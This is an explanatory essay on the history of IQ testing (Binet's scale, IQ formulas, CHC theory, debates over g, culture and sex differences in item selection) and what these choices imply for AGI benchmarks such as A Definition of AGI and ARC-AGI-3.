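# What the history of IQ testing implies for benchmarks of artificial general intelligence

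## How intelligence tests are built, and what AGI benchmarks borrow from them

An intelligence test is a set of short mental tasks that an examiner gives to a person under fixed conditions, to compare that person's performance with other people's. Schools, armies and employers have used such tests for more than a century, mostly to sort people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for an AI system with roughly a human's breadth of ability. An AGI benchmark is a test or scoring scheme meant to measure how close a system is to AGI. Several AGI benchmarks take their tasks, list of abilities or pass mark from the study of people.

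People have argued about intelligence tests for about as long as the tests have existed. Critics mainly object that seemingly technical decisions, such as which questions to keep or whom to count as average, involve judgments about whose abilities matter. An AGI benchmark that borrows these methods could inherit those judgments.

### Binet and Simon's scale

In 1904 the French minister of public instruction appointed the psychologist Alfred Binet to a commission on Paris schoolchildren who could not keep up in class. The commission concluded that these children needed special teaching, which required a way to identify them (Minton, 1998, *Introduction to New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level*). French schools already classified children as "normal" or "defective", but Binet thought the procedure was arbitrary and open to bias. Under this procedure, some normal children were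 mistakenly placed in institutions (Crump, 2021, *Intelligence Testing*).

Binet built the scale with Théodore Simon, a young physician. They tried out tasks on children aged two to twelve from schools, hospitals, orphanages and asylums, and kept those that separated children adults already considered normal from children they considered backward. The scale had thirty tasks, in rough order of difficulty. In the first, the examiner moves a lighted match and watches whether the child's eyes follow it. In the fourth, the child has to tell a piece of chocolate from a small cube of white wood by sight. In the last, the child has to give the difference between abstract words such as boredom and weariness.

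Binet (1905), in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, intended the scale only to establish a child's mental state on the day of the examination. He set aside the cause of any backwardness, made no forecast, and left open whether the child could improve. The scale produced a ranking, which could serve as a measurement for practical purposes. He denied that it measured intelligence in the strict sense, because intellectual qualities can't be laid end to end as lengths can.

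In 1908, after testing a large sample of normal children between three and thirteen, Binet and Simon regrouped the tasks by age so that the ranking could be expressed in years. A task went to the six-year level, for example, if at least 75% of six-year-olds passed it. A six-year-old who did as well as the average eight-year-old had a "mental level" of eight. American psychologists turned this into "mental age", which Minton points out implied an ordered course of development that Binet had not intended.

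### From mental age to IQ

A mental age of eight is good news for a six-year-old and bad news for a ten-year-old. The German psychologist William Stern therefore proposed a quotient, and Lewis Terman of Stanford University built it into the Stanford-Binet, his American revision of the scale. New World Encyclopedia's *Lewis Terman* gives the formula:

ratio IQ = (mental age ÷ chronological age) × 100

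A ten-year-old with a mental age of eight and a five-year-old with a mental age of four both score 80, although the older child is two years behind and the younger only one.

For adults the formula breaks down, because performance on the tasks does not keep rising with every birthday. Macmillan's *Early and Modern Tests of Mental Abilities* puts the difficulty as a question: should a 40-year-old who does as well as an average 20-year-old get an IQ of 50? Most current tests avoid the problem by comparing people with others of their own age. The result is a deviation IQ:

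deviation IQ = 100 + 15z

Here z is how many standard deviations a person's raw score is above or below the mean of the reference group, the people whose results define what counts as average, high or low. The standard deviation measures how widely the group's scores spread. If someone scores 60 on a test where people of the same age average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, z is 1 and the IQ is 115. The 100 and the 15 are conventions. If scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people have IQs between 85 and 115.

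If the test maker had instead drawn the reference group from people who average 60 on the test, the same answers would earn an IQ of 100. An IQ measures how a person performs relative to a reference group, so whoever chooses that group helps determine the score.

### Six choices

Choosing the reference group is one of six decisions that anyone who makes a test has to take.

1. Which abilities to measure. Before Binet, Francis Galton in England and James McKeen Cattell in the United States had concentrated on the senses and on simple physical measures; Cattell's list included reaction time and strength of grip. Binet wanted comprehension, reasoning and above all judgment.
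2. Which items to use. An item is a single question or task. Psychologists usually give several different tests together and score them as a group, which they call a battery. Binet insisted on variety: in a passage that Crump quotes, he wrote that one test signifies nothing but five or six signify something.
3. Which people to take as the reference group.
4. Which criterion to adopt. A criterion is the outside outcome, such as school marks or job performance, that the scores should predict. Cattell's programme came to grief here, since his students' scores bore no consistent relation to their college grades.
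5. How to combine the scores. Binet converted them into years. Many later psychologists have relied on the general factor, or g, the statistical factor that summarises the positive correlations among different mental tests.
6. What to use the result for. Binet had school placement in mind. Much early large-scale testing, according to *Educational Measurement* (2026), served to select personnel for the military and industry, and Terman hoped that tests would also further eugenics.

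In practice the sixth decision is often made first and shapes the others. Binet wanted to test how much of a passage a child could learn by heart in five minutes. He reluctantly dropped the exercise because he also wanted to fit at least ten tasks into an examination of no more than twenty minutes. This limit on the examiner's time helped determine which parts of memory counted towards a child's level.

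Modern test makers take much of their answer to the first question from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC), a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of correlations among test scores. It puts g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning with new material, acquired knowledge and processing speed in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Nearly all the major IQ tests have adopted CHC over the past three decades, according to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025). Many ideas from IQ testing have also reached AI through CHC.

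### What AGI benchmarks take over

The idea of AGI is older than the term, which Mark Gubrud used in a 1997 paper for systems that rival or surpass the human brain. Shane Legg, later of Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 as the title for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. The term has never had one agreed meaning. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither named a definition or a test. No test is generally accepted. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AGI arrived years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary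 point".

Arbitrary or not, it is the point that three prominent benchmarks use, each in its own way.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from CHC. It defines AGI as a system that at least matches a "well-educated adult" in the breadth and depth of its mental skills. It lists ten abilities derived from the theory, each worth 10% of the total score, and adapts human test batteries to test them. A score of 100% signifies AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories.

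*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, sets out its own list of ten faculties, drawn from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are building blocks such as attention, memory and reasoning, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine them. It proposes giving AI systems and people the same tasks under the same conditions. The people should be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This sample serves as the reference group, and its measured performance is what AI researchers call a human baseline. Researchers then calculate, for each faculty, what percentage of the sample the system outperforms.

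This is the deviation IQ expressed as a percentile. On a bell curve, the 50th percentile corresponds to an IQ of 100 and the 99th to about 135. Burnell and colleagues report only a profile of ten separate positions, whereas IQ tests and the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues also give a total score.

ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, borrows less from IQ batteries. It consists of small game-like environments without instructions, in which the player, human or machine, has to work out the rules and the goal. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so the benchmark counts actions. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. According to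 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels in a set-up that preserved its reasoning between requests. Its best score was 99.9% in that set-up and 62.7% in the foundation's standard one. The foundation had said beforehand that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

AGI benchmarks have borrowed the list of abilities, many of the items and the comparison with humans from IQ tests, but mostly not the practice of checking scores against real-world outcomes. Psychologists defend IQ tests largely by showing that scores predict outcomes in school, work and health. Hendrycks and colleagues state that their score does not directly predict automation or AI's spread through the economy, and Burnell and colleagues advise anyone who deploys a system to test it separately on the job it will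 do. Without evidence that scores predict outcomes, the case for these benchmarks depends more on the choice of abilities.

One advantage of using a human theory is that nobody designed CHC to make a particular AI company look good or bad. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of AGI, credits the psychometric approach for this, but adds that adapting the tests to machines, weighting them and deciding what counts as a pass are new choices that benchmark makers should disclose. For example, CHC supplies a list of abilities, but Hendrycks and colleagues chose to weight them equally for the sake of breadth, so hearing counts for as much as reasoning.

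AI researchers have borrowed more from human intelligence tests than from the scholarly arguments about them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes a debate about general intelligence in machines that has developed alongside the older debate about people, with little reference to it.

### The critics, and two separate claims

The best-known book criticising IQ testing is *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981, revised 1996) by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. It traces a line from the skull measurers of the nineteenth century to the IQ testers of the twentieth, and argues that both treated an abstraction as a thing inside the head and then used a number to rank people by worth. The psychologist Leon Kamin had already attacked the hereditarian position, which holds that differences in test scores are largely genetic, in *The Science and Politics of I.Q.* (1974). He re-examined the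 twin and adoption studies behind it and judged them too weak to show that IQ was heritable at all. Feminist philosophers of science later examined the concept of intelligence itself. Elizabeth Anderson argues that intelligence, like health, is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, so that values help to decide what falls under it. *Intelligence test*, an entry in DicoPolHiS, a dictionary of the political history of health, makes a related historical point by treating the measurement of intelligence as political as well as scientific from the start. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) extends this thinking to machine learning, arguing that the choice and weighting of tasks there depend on values in much the same way.

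In this literature, the claim that building a test involves value judgments tends to appear alongside the claim that those judgments served social hierarchy by helping people at the top explain why others belonged at the bottom.

The two claims need different evidence. Testing the first means going through the six choices and asking whether data alone could have settled them. The second requires historical evidence about who made the choices, what they wanted, and what schools, armies and governments did with the scores. It also covers two possibilities that are easy to confuse. A tester may build a test in order to keep people in their place, or may build it for some other reason and see others use it that way.

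Binet's case shows why the claims should be kept separate. He ranked judgment above memory because he thought judgment mattered most "for practical life". That was a value judgment, and he made it while trying to place children in suitable classes. But Crump also quotes him looking forward to comparisons of intellectual level by sex, social condition and race, and reports his hope for a society that would assign everyone tasks by aptitude. These views make it hard to call him simply an egalitarian. Terman then adapted much the same scale to a hereditarian programme that Binet had never endorsed. If one set of tasks could serve both men's purposes, the tasks alone cannot settle the second claim.

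The first claim seems easy to apply to AGI benchmarks, because somebody still has to make all six choices. The second is harder to apply, because a language model has no school place to lose. If a benchmark does help maintain a hierarchy among people, it must do so through someone other than the test-taker.

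## Choosing which abilities count as intelligence

Anyone who designs an intelligence test has to decide which differences between people to measure, such as how many digits they can repeat backwards, how well they judge distances, how fast they learn a tune or whether they can calm a frightened child. Experiments can inform this decision. Cattell's results, for example, suggested that reaction time and similar measures have little relation to college grades. But this is a reason to reject reaction time as a measure of intelligence only if one already assumes that grades are related to intelligence.

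### Intelligence as a thick concept

Anderson (2002), in *Situated knowledge and the interplay of value judgments and evidence*, traces the difficulty to the concept of intelligence itself. Intelligence is a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, who build on Anderson's work, use the example of "open-minded", which describes how someone tends to respond to new evidence and also commends them for it. A purely descriptive word like "left-handed" leaves open whether the trait is good or bad.

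Even if a psychologist could list everything the people of a town can do and measure all of it perfectly, the results would not show which abilities count as intelligence. To call an ability part of intelligence is partly to say that it is worth having, and the measurements contain no information about worth. The psychologist has to bring in some view of which abilities matter, and for what. On this account, experts have failed to agree on a list, and different cultures have different lists, because they start from different interests.

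The argument applies to the choice of abilities, not to their measurement. Once two psychologists have agreed to test digit span, their values do not change how many digits a child repeats, and Anderson accepts a limited kind of neutrality in research. The argument also does not imply that all lists of abilities are equally good. A doctor looking for early signs of dementia has good reason to test memory before general knowledge. But that reason depends on the doctor's purpose, and a test of intelligence in general has no such purpose to justify its list.

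### The Kpelle and Kenyan studies

*The Cultural Context of Learning and Thinking* (1971) describes experiments that the psychologist Michael Cole and his colleagues John Gay, Joseph Glick and Donald Sharp ran in the 1960s among the Kpelle, a rice-farming people in Liberia. In one, they laid out twenty familiar objects from four categories (foods, clothes, tools and kitchen utensils) and asked people to group the ones that belonged together. Psychologists generally regard sorting by category as the more advanced response. The Similarities test in the Wechsler batteries, the most widely used IQ tests, gives more credit for saying that two foods are both fruit than for saying that people eat both.

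Kpelle farmers tended to sort objects by use. They put the knife with the orange, because a knife cuts an orange, and the hoe with the potato. Glick later recounted that they said a wise man would do it this way. When an exasperated experimenter asked how a fool would do it, they made four neat piles, with the foods in one and the tools in another.

Textbooks often repeat this anecdote, but it doesn't show how many farmers would have answered the same way. For those who did, a low score would not have meant that they were unable to sort by category. They could do it, but thought it was stupid. A tester who stopped at their first answer would have concluded that they lacked the ability, when in fact they disagreed with the tester about which answer was clever.

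In a study published in 2001 as *The Relationship Between Academic and Practical Intelligence*, Robert Sternberg and his colleagues tested 85 children aged 12 to 15 in a rural village in western Kenya where parasitic infections were very common and families treated many illnesses with herbs. They wrote a test of whether the children knew which plant to use for which complaint and how to use it. The children also took a test of reasoning with visual patterns, vocabulary tests, and school tests in English and mathematics.

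Children's knowledge of herbal medicine had a negligible or negative correlation with their scores on the academic tests, even after the researchers allowed for family wealth and status. If a single general ability lay behind both, the correlation should have been positive. Sternberg and his colleagues suggest that children have limited time, and that families who expect a child to stay in the village may see more value in learning about herbs than in learning English.

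A study of 85 children in one village, with a single practical test, can't show that practical and academic ability are unrelated in general. A sceptic could object that the herbal test measured specialised knowledge, as a test of car engines would, but what counts as specialised depends on where the test maker lives. Most adults in the village had some use for herbal knowledge, whereas in London only a few hobbyists would.

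### Whether g can settle the boundary

The psychologists Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham think that researchers have to test people's performance to learn about mental ability, rather than rely on folk beliefs about intelligence. In a passage from their work that Warne highlighted on the web annotation service Hypothesis (2019), they argue that the popularity of these beliefs is no better evidence about the nature of intelligence than widespread belief in elves and goblins is evidence that they exist.

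Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations*, therefore set aside the word "intelligence" and study g, which they define as "the shared variance across a set of intercorrelating cognitive tasks". This approach is appealing because "statistical observation", rather than anyone's values, determines which abilities belong to g. In another annotation, Warne responds to a psychology textbook's claim that a test of memory and reasoning simply offers a different definition of intelligence from a test of grip strength, shoe size, hunting skills or Candy Crush. He calls the claim silly and points out that performance at video games does correlate with intelligence test scores.

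They reasoned that if g were a product of Western culture, it should be hardest to find in non-Western, non-industrialised countries. They collected 97 existing datasets from 31 such countries in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and Asia, covering 50,103 people, and looked for a general factor in each. Because deciding how many factors to extract can be very subjective, they chose their methods in advance. Warne reports the results in *Is Intelligence Just A Western Concept?* (2025), an article on the website of RIOT IQ, a company that sells an IQ test. Of the 97 samples, 71 produced a single factor. Another 23 produced several correlated factors, which yielded a general factor when analysed further. A general factor therefore appeared in 94 of the 97 samples, and it was about as strong as in Western samples.

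Some of the data came from researchers who doubted that g existed or mattered much, and g appeared in their data too, with three ambiguous exceptions. Warne considers this particularly strong evidence because sceptics would have been the most likely to include tests that broke the pattern. One of the sceptics' datasets, published by Sternberg and colleagues in 2001, is almost certainly the Kenyan one.

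The same children can supply evidence for both sides because a general factor depends on which tests in a battery correlate with one another. Suppose a battery contains tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, visual patterns and herbal medicine. The three academic tests correlate at 0.5 with one another, and the herbal test correlates at zero with all of them. The strongest factor in these data will account for half of the total variation in scores, but the herbal test will contribute nothing to it.

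The factors that emerge depend on which tests the test maker includes. Suppose the test maker replaces two of the academic tests with tests of fishing and weather prediction, which correlate at 0.6 with herbal knowledge and with each other, but not with the remaining academic test. The strongest factor will now consist of the three practical tests and exclude the academic one. With all six tests in the battery, two factors of nearly equal strength will appear, and there will be no general factor.

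Psychometricians answer that real data do not look like this. Nearly all mental tests correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. In *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, for instance, 217 adults in Ecuador took 11 tests, and all 55 pairs had large positive correlations. Different batteries also seem to measure the same g. In *Just one g* (2004), Wendy Johnson and colleagues compared the results of 436 adults who had taken three batteries. The batteries' general factors correlated at 0.99 or more, so people who had a high g score on one battery also had high g scores on the others.

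This is a good answer to the charge that g is an accident of one battery, but a weaker answer to Anderson. Psychologists had designed all three of Johnson's batteries to measure mental abilities as they understood them, and none included anything like herbal medicine. Warne and Burningham's definition has the same limit, because someone has to decide which tasks are "cognitive" before calculating what they share. Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, describes the field's history as a closed circuit in which researchers used their definitions, measurements and explanations of intelligence to refine one another, with too little correction from outside.

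*More than just 1 g* cites high-quality evidence that the tests in a battery that most strongly reflect g also tend to be more culture-loaded. In this research, a test's culture loading is roughly how much of it publishers have to rewrite for use in another country.

Even if g did settle what general ability is, it would leave most of the list of abilities undecided. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li point out that g is at the top of a hierarchy, above broad families of abilities and narrow skills. Researchers still disagree about the number, names and content of the families, which change with the set of tests used. A test maker who wants a profile of ten abilities cannot use g to choose them.

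Warne and Burningham state that their study can't be used to compare levels of ability in different societies. According to Fradera, who summarised it for the British Psychological Society, they also doubt that people will ever agree worldwide on what "intelligence" means. This comes close to accepting Anderson's point about the word, but they don't treat it as a reason to stop the research. They found a robust pattern in how people perform on a certain kind of test. Whether that kind of test covers what people have in mind when they praise someone's intelligence is a separate question. The example of elves and goblins doesn't settle it, because the existence of elves doesn't depend on what people value, whereas an ability becomes part of a thick concept partly because people value it.

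Some researchers want to define AGI statistically as well. In *Defining Intelligence*, Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai say it reflects what artificial systems' performances on different tests have in common. They conclude that current evidence better supports the terms "artificial achievement" and "artificial expertise" than "artificial intelligence". Under their definition, AI companies would not decide what counts as AGI, but somebody would still have to choose the tests.

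### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Most benchmark makers who borrow from psychology want a list of abilities more than they want g, and CHC supplies one. Psychologists built it with factor analysis. A researcher gives many tests to many people, calculates how strongly each pair of tests correlates, and looks for a smaller number of dimensions that would reproduce those correlations. If people who are good at continuing a series of shapes are also good at continuing a series of numbers, but less reliably good at vocabulary, the analysis will group the two series tests together. The researcher then has to look at the group and name it.

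In the 1940s, Raymond Cattell divided general ability into fluid reasoning, which people use on new problems, and crystallised knowledge, which they acquire from their culture. His student John Horn added further broad abilities. John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 datasets and published a three-level model of abilities in 1993. Kevin McGrew combined the Cattell-Horn and Carroll models. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises it, McGrew's version has 16 broad abilities below g and, below those, more than 80 narrow ones, such as induction or spatial scanning.

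Factor analysis can't find an ability that nobody tested, so these findings depend on which tests psychologists had already chosen to give. If twentieth-century testers gave hundreds of vocabulary tests and hardly any tests of smell, the resulting list of abilities will be detailed for vocabulary and sketchy for smell, whatever the human mind is like. CHC now also influences the choice of tests, because publishers build tests to fit it, and people's results on those tests become data for assessing CHC.

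Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC "the most empirically validated model of human intelligence", but they also refer readers to a paper that disputes much of the case for it, *Challenges to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll Theory* (2019), by Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom. Canivez and Youngstrom object that the theory joins two contradictory models, since Horn rejected g and Carroll thought the evidence for it overwhelming. They also question the broad abilities, because when independent researchers reanalyse the major test batteries, g tends to account for most of the reliable variation, several broad abilities account for little beyond it, and some do not appear as separate factors at all. Finally, they see little evidence that interpreting profiles of broad-ability scores helps psychologists diagnose or teach children better.

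A profile of ten abilities may add less information to a person's total score than it appears to. It seems to add more for machines, given how uneven GPT-5's scores were. But uneven scores don't show that CHC's categories suit machines. The categories describe how scores vary from one person to another, and a language model's strengths and weaknesses may not divide the same way. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) notes that a factor loading "records association in a fitted model, not an internal mechanism".

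CHC does have a practical advantage as a source of abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that psychologists settled its structure beforehand, so a developer cannot quietly drop an ability from the definition because their system does badly on it.

### The ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*

*A Definition of AGI* is the most direct transfer of CHC to machines, because McGrew co-wrote it. Its ten abilities are a modified version of his 16 broad CHC abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out smell, touch, awareness of bodily movement, physical coordination, and specialised knowledge. They group mental speed, reaction speed and a little of the speed of movement under one heading, and they divide long-term memory into storage and retrieval, as more recent versions of CHC also do. Google DeepMind's rival list of ten faculties, from Burnell and colleagues,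 divides the mind differently.

The examples in the table come from the paper, and the scores, out of ten for each ability, are the authors' own.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a word problem about buying pens | 4 | 10 |
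| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat pattern that will not fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
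| Auditory processing | Decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Splitting long-term memory into storage and retrieval affects the total. If the two counted as one ability, with their scores averaged, GPT-5 would have 55 points out of 90, or 61%.

The general knowledge section shows most clearly where the list comes from. It gives two points each to common sense, science, social science, history and culture. The four history examples concern the Congress of Vienna, the American civil rights movement, the end of the Cold War, and a pose in ancient Greek and Roman sculpture. The current affairs example is to name the president of the United States. Not every example is Western, as one in social science is about Iran's Guardian Council. Still, a historian in Jakarta might reasonably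 wonder why the examples include Vienna in 1815 but not Bandung in 1955, where 29 Asian and African governments met.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are "specific to the English language and are not culturally agnostic" and that the knowledge questions are necessarily selective. They add that future researchers could adapt the tests to other languages and cultures. The examples only illustrate each ability, and passing them does not prove that a system has it.

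In one case, though, the ability itself is slanted, so new examples would not help. "English usage", defined as knowledge of writing in English, including capitalisation, punctuation and spelling, is worth three of the ten points for reading and writing. That is more than planning and adaptation together, which get a point each. The category comes from CHC, which has a narrow ability of the same name, presumably because so many of the people whose results went into the theory sat their tests in English. A system would gain or lose these points on its English alone, however well or badly it wrote Swahili.

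A test with this kind of slant can give a child a low score that reflects the child's home more than the child's mind. The leading language models learn from enormous quantities of English text, so the slant is more likely to inflate their scores. A model could earn every point for general knowledge and for reading and writing while performing badly in most of the world's languages, and its score would not show this weakness.

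The totals in the table are now old, and the 57% describes a model that is well over a year old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a survey from April 2026, used the same two figures. Anyone may apply the framework to a newer system, but it is a set of task descriptions that people must assess by hand, and its authors expect different graders to give different scores.

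One of them, Adam Khoja, estimates in an update to *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) that there is a 50% chance that a system will score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

### Leaving out physical skill

Hendrycks and colleagues exclude touch and movement because they are interested in what a mind can do, not in "the quality of its actuators or sensors". A good argument for this is that paralysis does not make a person less intelligent, and a definition of intelligence should not imply that it does.

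But a person who becomes deaf does not become less intelligent either, and the framework gives ten points to auditory processing, two more to working memory for sounds, and another ten to vision. GPT-4 scored zero for both vision and hearing because, according to the paper, it could not process images or sound. Those zeros look very much like a judgment on its sensors. Three of the auditory points depend on the system's voice, including whether it sounds natural or robotic, and one of the points for speed is for skill in moving a mouse pointer. In practice, the framework includes the senses and movements that matter for using a computer and excludes those that matter for most other things.

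Excluding physical abilities may be sensible for software, but it is hard to justify from psychology. "A Definition of AGI" describes bodily-movement abilities as something that "alternative frameworks" propose, and cites Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences. But McGrew's list of CHC abilities includes them, along with touch, smell and physical coordination. If these four had been given the same weight as the other ten, and GPT-5 had scored zero on all four, its total would have been 57 points out of 140, or 41%.

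*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, similarly does not require AGI to be able to do physical tasks, though it counts that ability as a gain in generality. It rates performance from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman", and rates generality separately.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, find the exclusion of physical tasks unexplained and puzzling, because physical tasks are no harder to specify than mental ones. The computing pioneer Steve Wozniak, for example, proposed a concrete test in which a machine has to walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee. "Unexplained" is slightly unfair to Morris and colleagues, who observe that robots lag behind other AI and that most definitions of AGI concern non-physical tasks. But a lag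 in robotics is a reason to expect machines to fail a physical test, not a reason to leave the test out.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider ranking mental abilities above physical ones a value judgment that can influence which machines people build. Hendrycks and colleagues put physical work under a separate heading, "Replacement AI", for systems that can do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. By either group's definition, a system that cannot change a dressing, lay a brick or cook a meal can still have general intelligence.

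## Choosing and discarding test questions

Test makers write more items than they need, try them out on people and discard many of them. They usually discard an item because nearly everyone gets it right or wrong, or because people who do well on the rest of the test do no better on it than others. But a trial can also show how different groups do on each item, and test makers can use this information to decide, within limits, how far apart the groups will score by choosing which items to keep.

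Suppose a test maker has tried out 60 items. On 20 of them, 60% of men and 50% of women answer correctly. On another 20 the figures are reversed, and on the last 20 both sexes score 55%. The final test will have 40 items. If the test maker uses the two sets on which the sexes differ, men and women both average 55%. If the test maker uses the set that favours men and the neutral set, men average 57.5% and women 52.5%, a gap of five points. With the set that favours women and the neutral set, women lead by five points instead. The same people could therefore show no gap, or a gap in either direction, depending on which items the test maker keeps.

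This works only because some items favour men and others favour women. If men led by five to ten points on all 60 items, the test maker could adjust the overall lead within that range by choosing different items, but could not eliminate it.

### Balancing the sexes

The variability hypothesis holds that men's abilities are more spread out than women's, so that men outnumber women among both the most and the least able, even if the averages are equal. Grégoire (2024), in *Intellectual Differences Between Boys and Girls, 35 Years of Evolution in France*, traces it to the nineteenth-century writer Havelock Ellis, who wanted to explain why men outnumbered women both in institutions for the "mentally retarded" and among eminent intellectuals.

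Two American psychologists tested such claims. Helen Thompson, later Helen Thompson Woolley, gave 25 men and 25 women at the University of Chicago a long series of sensory, motor and intellectual tests, and published the results in 1903 as *The Mental Traits of Sex*. The men's and women's scores overlapped heavily, and she attributed most of the remaining differences to how families and schools treat boys and girls from infancy. Leta Hollingworth tested the variability hypothesis. In 1914 she and Helen Montague published measurements of 1,000 newborn boys and 1,000 newborn girls, and found no general tendency for the boys to vary more. She also studied people whom New York's authorities had referred for mental deficiency. Males outnumbered females, but mainly among the young. Hollingworth attributed this to the fact that a boy who could not hold down a job soon came to official notice, while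 a girl of the same ability could spend years doing housework at home.

The size of newborn babies is weak evidence about adult intellect, so Hollingworth had not refuted the hypothesis. Later results are mixed. Grégoire cites some studies that found a wider spread among males. He also cites one of almost all Scottish eleven-year-olds in which the extra boys were mainly among the lowest scorers, which supports the hypothesis only at the low end.

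In 1913 a group of testing experts met informally at a conference in Buffalo and discussed whether Binet's scale needed separate standards, or separate tests, for the two sexes. According to Brigham's *Variable Factors in the Binet Tests* (1917), they said they did not know. In 1916 Terman found that girls scored slightly higher on average than boys between the ages of five and thirteen.

When Terman and Maud Merrill revised the Stanford-Binet in 1937, they did not use separate standards for boys and girls. They wrote that a few tests (individual tasks in the scale) which "yielded largest sex differences were early eliminated as probably unfair". They may have removed more than a few. *Human Intelligence* (Jarvik, 1975), a review of research on sex differences, puts the number at more than 30, citing Quinn McNemar's 1942 analysis of the scale. Even so, girls had higher IQs up to the age of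 five and boys from five and a half to fifteen, and the differences were statistically significant.

David Wechsler did much the same with his first adult scale. He gave a cube-analysis task to over 1,000 people and then left it out because men did so much better on it. He acknowledged that the choice of tests "can prejudice or determine in advance what the findings will be".

In a similar case, researchers preparing for a 1932 survey of Scotland's eleven-year-olds tried out a page of cube-counting on nearly 1,300 children of that age in Halifax, in the north of England. Boys counted the cubes much better than girls, so the researchers replaced the page with one on which children had to write the right digit under each of a series of pictures. Tasks of this kind tend to favour girls, who do clearly better than boys on Wechsler's closely related Coding task, in which children copy symbols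 against the clock. The new page worked badly, and the researchers stopped tabulating its results.

Even after such pruning, sex differences remain on individual subtests. Jarvik gives the results of the 850 men and 850 women on whom Wechsler standardised a later adult scale. The men averaged about 10.3 on Arithmetic and the women about 9.2, but the women did much better on Digit Symbol, the adult version of Coding. If Wechsler had counted Digit Symbol twice and left out Arithmetic, women's IQs would have risen relative to men's. *Sex/gender differences in general cognitive abilities* (2024) also says that the choice of battery may influence the differences researchers find.

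Grégoire thinks critics make too much of the discarded tasks, and calls their effect marginal. Seven of the eleven parts of Wechsler's first scale came from tests that the US Army had used in 1917 to select soldiers, and the Army had no reason to balance the scores of men and women. Grégoire advised on several recent Wechsler scales, which gives him inside knowledge but also a stake in the answer. He says the developers of those scales were unwilling to drop tasks just because they might disadvantage women.

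His French data support him in one respect. In the children's scale published in France in 1981, boys' average IQ was almost a fifth of a standard deviation, or about three points, higher than girls', so any attempt by the test makers to equalize the scores had not fully worked. The gap shrank in the next edition and was no longer statistically significant from 2005 onwards. Boys' leads in vocabulary and general knowledge also disappeared by the 2016 edition, while girls kept an advantage of about 0.3 standard deviations in processing speed. The publishers had rewritten many of the questions by then, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the change was in the children.

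### Why the testers left race and class gaps alone

Terman and Merrill thought that large sex differences made an item "probably unfair", but they did not apply this principle to items with large differences between social classes or races. Joseph (2015) emphasizes this difference in treatment in *Genetics and IQ*, a polemic against hereditarian research. He quotes Arthur Jensen, the best-known American defender of IQ tests, who wrote that balancing the sexes rests on "the assumption that the sexes do not really differ in general intelligence". Joseph argues that, by the same reasoning, leaving the class and race gaps in place assumes that classes and races really do differ. He also quotes the psychologist Ken Richardson, who says that test makers could have eliminated or exaggerated those gaps by exactly the same process.

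The inconsistency wasn't inevitable. *Test fairness* (Camilli, 2006) reports that Binet had already worried about items that put poorer children at a disadvantage, and had removed some that depended too heavily on home training or language. Terman, however, predicted in 1916 that future research would reveal "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence", so he had little reason to blame the items when such differences appeared.

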